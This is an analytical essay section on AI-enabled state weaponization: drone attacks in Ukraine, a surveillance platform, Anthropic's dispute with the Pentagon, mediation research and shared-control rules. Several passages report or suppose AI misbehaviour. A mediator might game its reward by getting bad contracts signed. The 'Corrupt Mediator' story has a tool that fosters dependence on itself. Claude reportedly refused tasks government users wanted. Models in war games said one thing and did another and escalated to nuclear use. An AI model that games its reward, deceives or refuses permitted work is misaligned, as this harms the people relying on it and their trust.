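In Critch and Russell's sketch, fear and oppression follow from mass killing, but in southern Ukraine smaller attacks have produced them. A UN commission found that Russian forces had used short-range drones against civilians along more than 300 kilometers of the Dnipro's right bank, according to the United Nations' *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (2025). The commission concluded that the attacks were crimes against humanity, specifically murder and forcible transfer of population, as UN News' *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (2025) reported. Washington Examiner's *UN report accuses Russia of crimes against humanity in Kherson drone strikes* quotes the phrase "permanent climate of terror". The commission blamed Russian operators, so its findings are evidence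 of what small drones can do to a population, not of what AI adds. Autonomy would let an army do the same over a larger area without training more pilots.

TASRA barely covers repression that stops short of killing. Critch and Russell list "law enforcement" among the settings for Type 6 but never describe it. Their one story involving the police illustrates diffusion of responsibility. Employers use a free prediction tool to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same tool to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests raise the predicted chance of arrest for similar people. The result is deeply unfair, but no government intended to oppress anyone.

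Russell had already dealt with deliberate repression in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film that he helped create and narrated. Scott describes the film as showing swarms of drones as agents of political repression. Maas and colleagues wrote that their doubts about drone swarms might not apply to internal repression and genocide. A genocide within one country would clearly be Type 6, but it would not meet their definition of a global catastrophe, however many people died, because they require deaths in several regions.

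Mali's surveillance platform, probably built by one consultant using Claude, is a documented case that involves no weapon. Its 25 million SIM cards are roughly one per person in the country. Secret police forces used to need thousands of clerks and informers to watch a population, and any of them could refuse, leak or do the job badly. If one consultant and a few AI models can replace much of that staff, a government needs far fewer people's cooperation. Russell's argument about drones without pilots rests on the same reduced need for cooperation.

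The platform belongs in Type 6 if the intelligence service wanted it to find people to arrest or kill. If the service only wanted to know who was talking to whom, TASRA's question about intent has no obvious answer, although people who know the state is watching may stop speaking freely.

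## Refusal, mediation and shared control as remedies

A government that uses AI to replace thousands of clerks or drone pilots still needs people to build that AI, and those people can refuse. Critch and Russell write that refusing to help design lethal autonomous weapons may seem to be computer scientists' only option against state weaponization, but they also propose AI mediation and rules for sharing control of powerful systems, which they consider more constructive. They think any given attempt is unlikely to succeed, but the possible benefit is large enough to justify trying.

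### Anthropic's refusal

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on the military's use of Claude and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a narrow disagreement. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for them already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. During the talks the company gave up most of the remaining restrictions, keeping only those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

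Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. That objection would weaken as models improved. He objected to surveillance partly because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that would remain however much the technology improved.

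The Pentagon's case began with the principle that the government, not a supplier, decides how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, added in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it, so it had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

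A better version of the Pentagon's argument doesn't require sabotage. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty simply by reserving control over lawful uses. A model trained to refuse some requests could also refuse one at a bad moment without anyone at the company intending it.

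On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designations followed in March under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute.

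### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had dropped its claim about remote access and argued only that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. Lin found no real basis for that fear. Michael had called the company hostile on 2 March, but two days later he emailed it to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

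Lin's ruling protects a company's right to criticize the government more clearly than its right to refuse. She wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) welcomed the decision but noted that it left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech.

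On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's view that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because it favored more regulation of AI. The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted. Lin had discussed one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model.

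At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He took this as a reason to distrust Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic had cited much the same problem as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

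On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *The D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, similarly warns that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk. Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

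### Did other suppliers fill the gap?

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). At the end of August, xAI's and OpenAI's chatbots joined Google's on the military's general AI platform, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Eleven days later, Vincent reported that the move away from Claude was nearly complete (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

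It is less clear that the replacements will do what Anthropic's terms forbade. In January, Hegseth had ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause. Biddle (2026) uncovered records showing that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

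Anthropic's refusal therefore lost the company a customer and the Pentagon some months of work, but it didn't deprive the military of capable AI. A refusal by every leading laboratory would have been more effective, and some of their staff might have supported it, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities. Even then, Hegseth's threat to compel supply suggests that a government might not accept the refusal.

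Critch and Russell had in mind a different kind of refusal, by scientists who won't design a weapon. That may be harder for a government to overcome, because it can requisition a finished general-purpose model but can't easily force a reluctant researcher to do good work. But as general-purpose models get better at programming, a weapons program depends less on any particular researcher.

### The game with Alice, Bob and Medi

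Refusal leaves the reasons for war untouched, and Critch and Russell hope that AI could reduce them. A mediation tool, for instance, might help two countries that would both gain from a treaty but can't agree on its terms. They turn this into a research problem with a cooperative video game for two people and an AI assistant:

- Alice can see the goal of the game but has no controller.
- Bob, on the other side of the world, has the screen and the controller but can't see the goal.
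- Medi, the assistant, offers Alice a list of messages that she could send to Bob.

Alice can send one of Medi's messages without losing points. She can also write her own, but she loses points for doing so, which represent the time and attention that writing takes. The team's score is Bob's score in the video game minus the points Alice loses.

Suppose writing a message loses the team 3 points but lets Bob score 10, so the team gets 7. If Alice instead uses a vaguer message suggested by Medi, with no deduction, and Bob scores only 8, the team gets 8. Critch and Russell expect Alice's messages to be far better than Medi's at first. The research question is whether Medi can learn to make useful suggestions by practicing with many different people and games.

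The game is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a team whose members each see only part of the situation and share a single score. Nobody gains by lying because everyone shares the score. The game therefore tests whether an AI can help people communicate, which is only part of what a mediator between hostile states has to do.

In the two-sided version, Alice and Bob have separate goals, and each can take actions that affect both. Medi suggests messages to both players. It can also send them the same message at once, which becomes a contract if both accept. In this version, the players can have something to hide, and Medi's score becomes a problem. Critch and Russell don't specify the score, but if Medi earned points for every signed contract, it might learn to get signatures on bad ones.

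Critch and Russell describe how a mediation tool could fail in a story called "The Corrupt Mediator". Many governments adopt a negotiation tool that its developers trained to increase its own use. It keeps settling small disputes to the satisfaction of the staff involved, but the agreements become so complex that the governments can't manage without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. The story illustrates the "worse than expected" type of risk because nobody intended the harm, but the tool is the same kind that Critch and Russell recommend as a remedy for state weaponization.

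### Evidence on mediation and on crises

In the closest experiment to a working Medi, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to mediate between members of the public in Britain as they discussed political questions in small groups (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). Each member wrote an opinion. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and applied a voting rule to those predictions to choose which statement to present. Members then criticized the statement, and the system revised it.

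The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and opinions within the groups tended to move closer together. This is a modest lead over amateur mediators, but it is still good evidence that a language model can find wording that people who disagree will accept. Unlike states, however, the participants had no armies, could lose nothing by agreeing, and had little reason to misrepresent what they wanted.

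Language models have done much worse when playing the leaders themselves. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. The models could announce one intention and act on another, and their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose to give in or withdraw, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

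Developers have since replaced all three models, and a model may act more recklessly in a game than it would when advising a real government. The AI in Payne's high-stakes games also played for one side, with no mediator, so the games don't test Critch and Russell's proposal directly. The favorable evidence on mediation so far comes from people with little at stake. A useful next experiment would add a mediator to Payne's crises and count how many still turned nuclear.

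### Sharing control of a powerful system

Critch and Russell also worry that states will fight over AI itself. If rivals could share control of one powerful system, they would have less reason to fight for it. The rule for sharing control has to work for parties with different aims and different beliefs about what will happen.

Different beliefs create a trade-off between fairness and agreement. A bet can look good to both sides even though only one can really expect to gain. Similarly, Medi could close a deal by proposing a plan that is excellent for Alice and terrible for Bob if Bob can't see that in advance, which seems unfair to him. But if Medi offers only plans that it predicts will treat both equitably, Bob may find them unattractive and walk away.

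*Servant of Many Masters* (2017), an earlier paper by Critch and Russell, works out the mathematics for a machine that acts for several parties. The machine follows a Pareto optimal policy, which means that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, with each party judging by its own beliefs. If the parties share beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the machine should maximize a weighted sum of their interests, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell proved that if the parties' beliefs differ, the weights have to shift. Each party's weight grows or shrinks according to how well its beliefs predicted what the machine observed.

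The update multiplies each party's current weight by the probability that party gave to the event that happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. If Alice gives an event a probability of 0.8, Bob gives it 0.2, and it happens, Alice's weight becomes 0.8 and Bob's becomes 0.2.

- Alice: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- Bob: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1
- After dividing by the total of 0.5, Alice has a weight of 0.8 and Bob 0.2.

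If the same thing happens again with the same forecasts, Alice's weight rises to about 0.94. A party that gives an event a probability of zero loses all its weight if the event occurs, and never gets it back.

The weights determine how much each party's interests count, but a party with a smaller weight can end up with nothing rather than a smaller share. Suppose the machine has to divide a resource after the first event, and each side values it in proportion to the amount it gets. A unit given to Alice now counts four times as much as one given to Bob, so the machine gives her everything. If the event hadn't happened, Bob would have received everything. Beforehand, each side thought it had an 80% chance of getting the whole resource, which looked better than a guaranteed half, so both had good reason to sign.

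States might well sign such an agreement, since governments often trust their own forecasts more than their rivals', but keeping it would be much harder. A state loses influence under the rule just after events have surprised it, when it may feel most threatened, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. A state that expected to lose more influence might try to seize the system while it still could, causing the conflict that sharing was supposed to prevent.

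There are also practical obstacles. States would have to reveal what they believe, including beliefs based on secret intelligence, and might misstate those beliefs to gain an advantage. They would also need to trust whoever records what happened, since a disagreement about who fired first, for example, would turn into one about who controls the machine.

States accept fixed shares of power in the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members keep their vetoes however badly they misjudge events. One compromise would let the weights shift but guarantee each party a minimum, say 0.3. This would no longer be Pareto optimal, because both sides would prefer some other bet, but the losing side would have more reason to stay. That seems worth the lost efficiency, since even a perfectly efficient agreement is useless if the parties don't keep it.

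Critch and Russell say the trade-off would disappear only if the difference in beliefs did. If Alice and Bob give the event the same probability, their weights don't change. Critch and Russell suggest that mediation tools could help resolve such differences, so part of Medi's job is to get rivals to agree on facts before they bargain.

### Russell's ban and the talks in Geneva

The TASRA section on state weaponization mentions AI that could broker peace treaties, but it does not propose a ban on autonomous weapons. Russell has campaigned elsewhere for a ban that targets the physical weapons rather than the software.

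Russell and six other researchers with a range of views on autonomous weapons published a plan for regulating them in *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019). They recommended a temporary moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using anti-personnel lethal autonomous weapons, with possible exceptions for some classes of weapon. To keep such weapons from spreading, they proposed international controls on large-scale sales of robots that buyers could arm. They also suggested building limits into the machines, such as geofencing (which stops a drone from operating outside a set area), hard-wired kill switches, and control systems on chips that nobody can reprogram.

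Inspectors could check features like these in a factory, which would make a ban easier to verify. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly relies on inspections and industry declarations for chemicals that also have civilian uses. Without limits on the hardware, a ban would be very hard to enforce, because a software update may be enough to turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. Russell's argument with the Turkish ambassador about the Kargu-2 shows how easily a government could deny that a weapon is autonomous.

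An army at war would not welcome the same limits. Russia and Ukraine need to update their drones frequently to cope with jamming and new defenses, so neither is likely to install chips that prevent updates. A ban would have been easier to introduce before they were making drones by the million. A moratorium that covered only weapons aimed at people would still allow drones that hunt other drones, though Ukraine's experience suggests that armies would want to make both in the same factories.

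Governments have moved a little closer to a treaty. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the conference did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both are building up the forces that Russell's ban would restrict, so a text they can accept may well omit the hardware controls needed to verify compliance.
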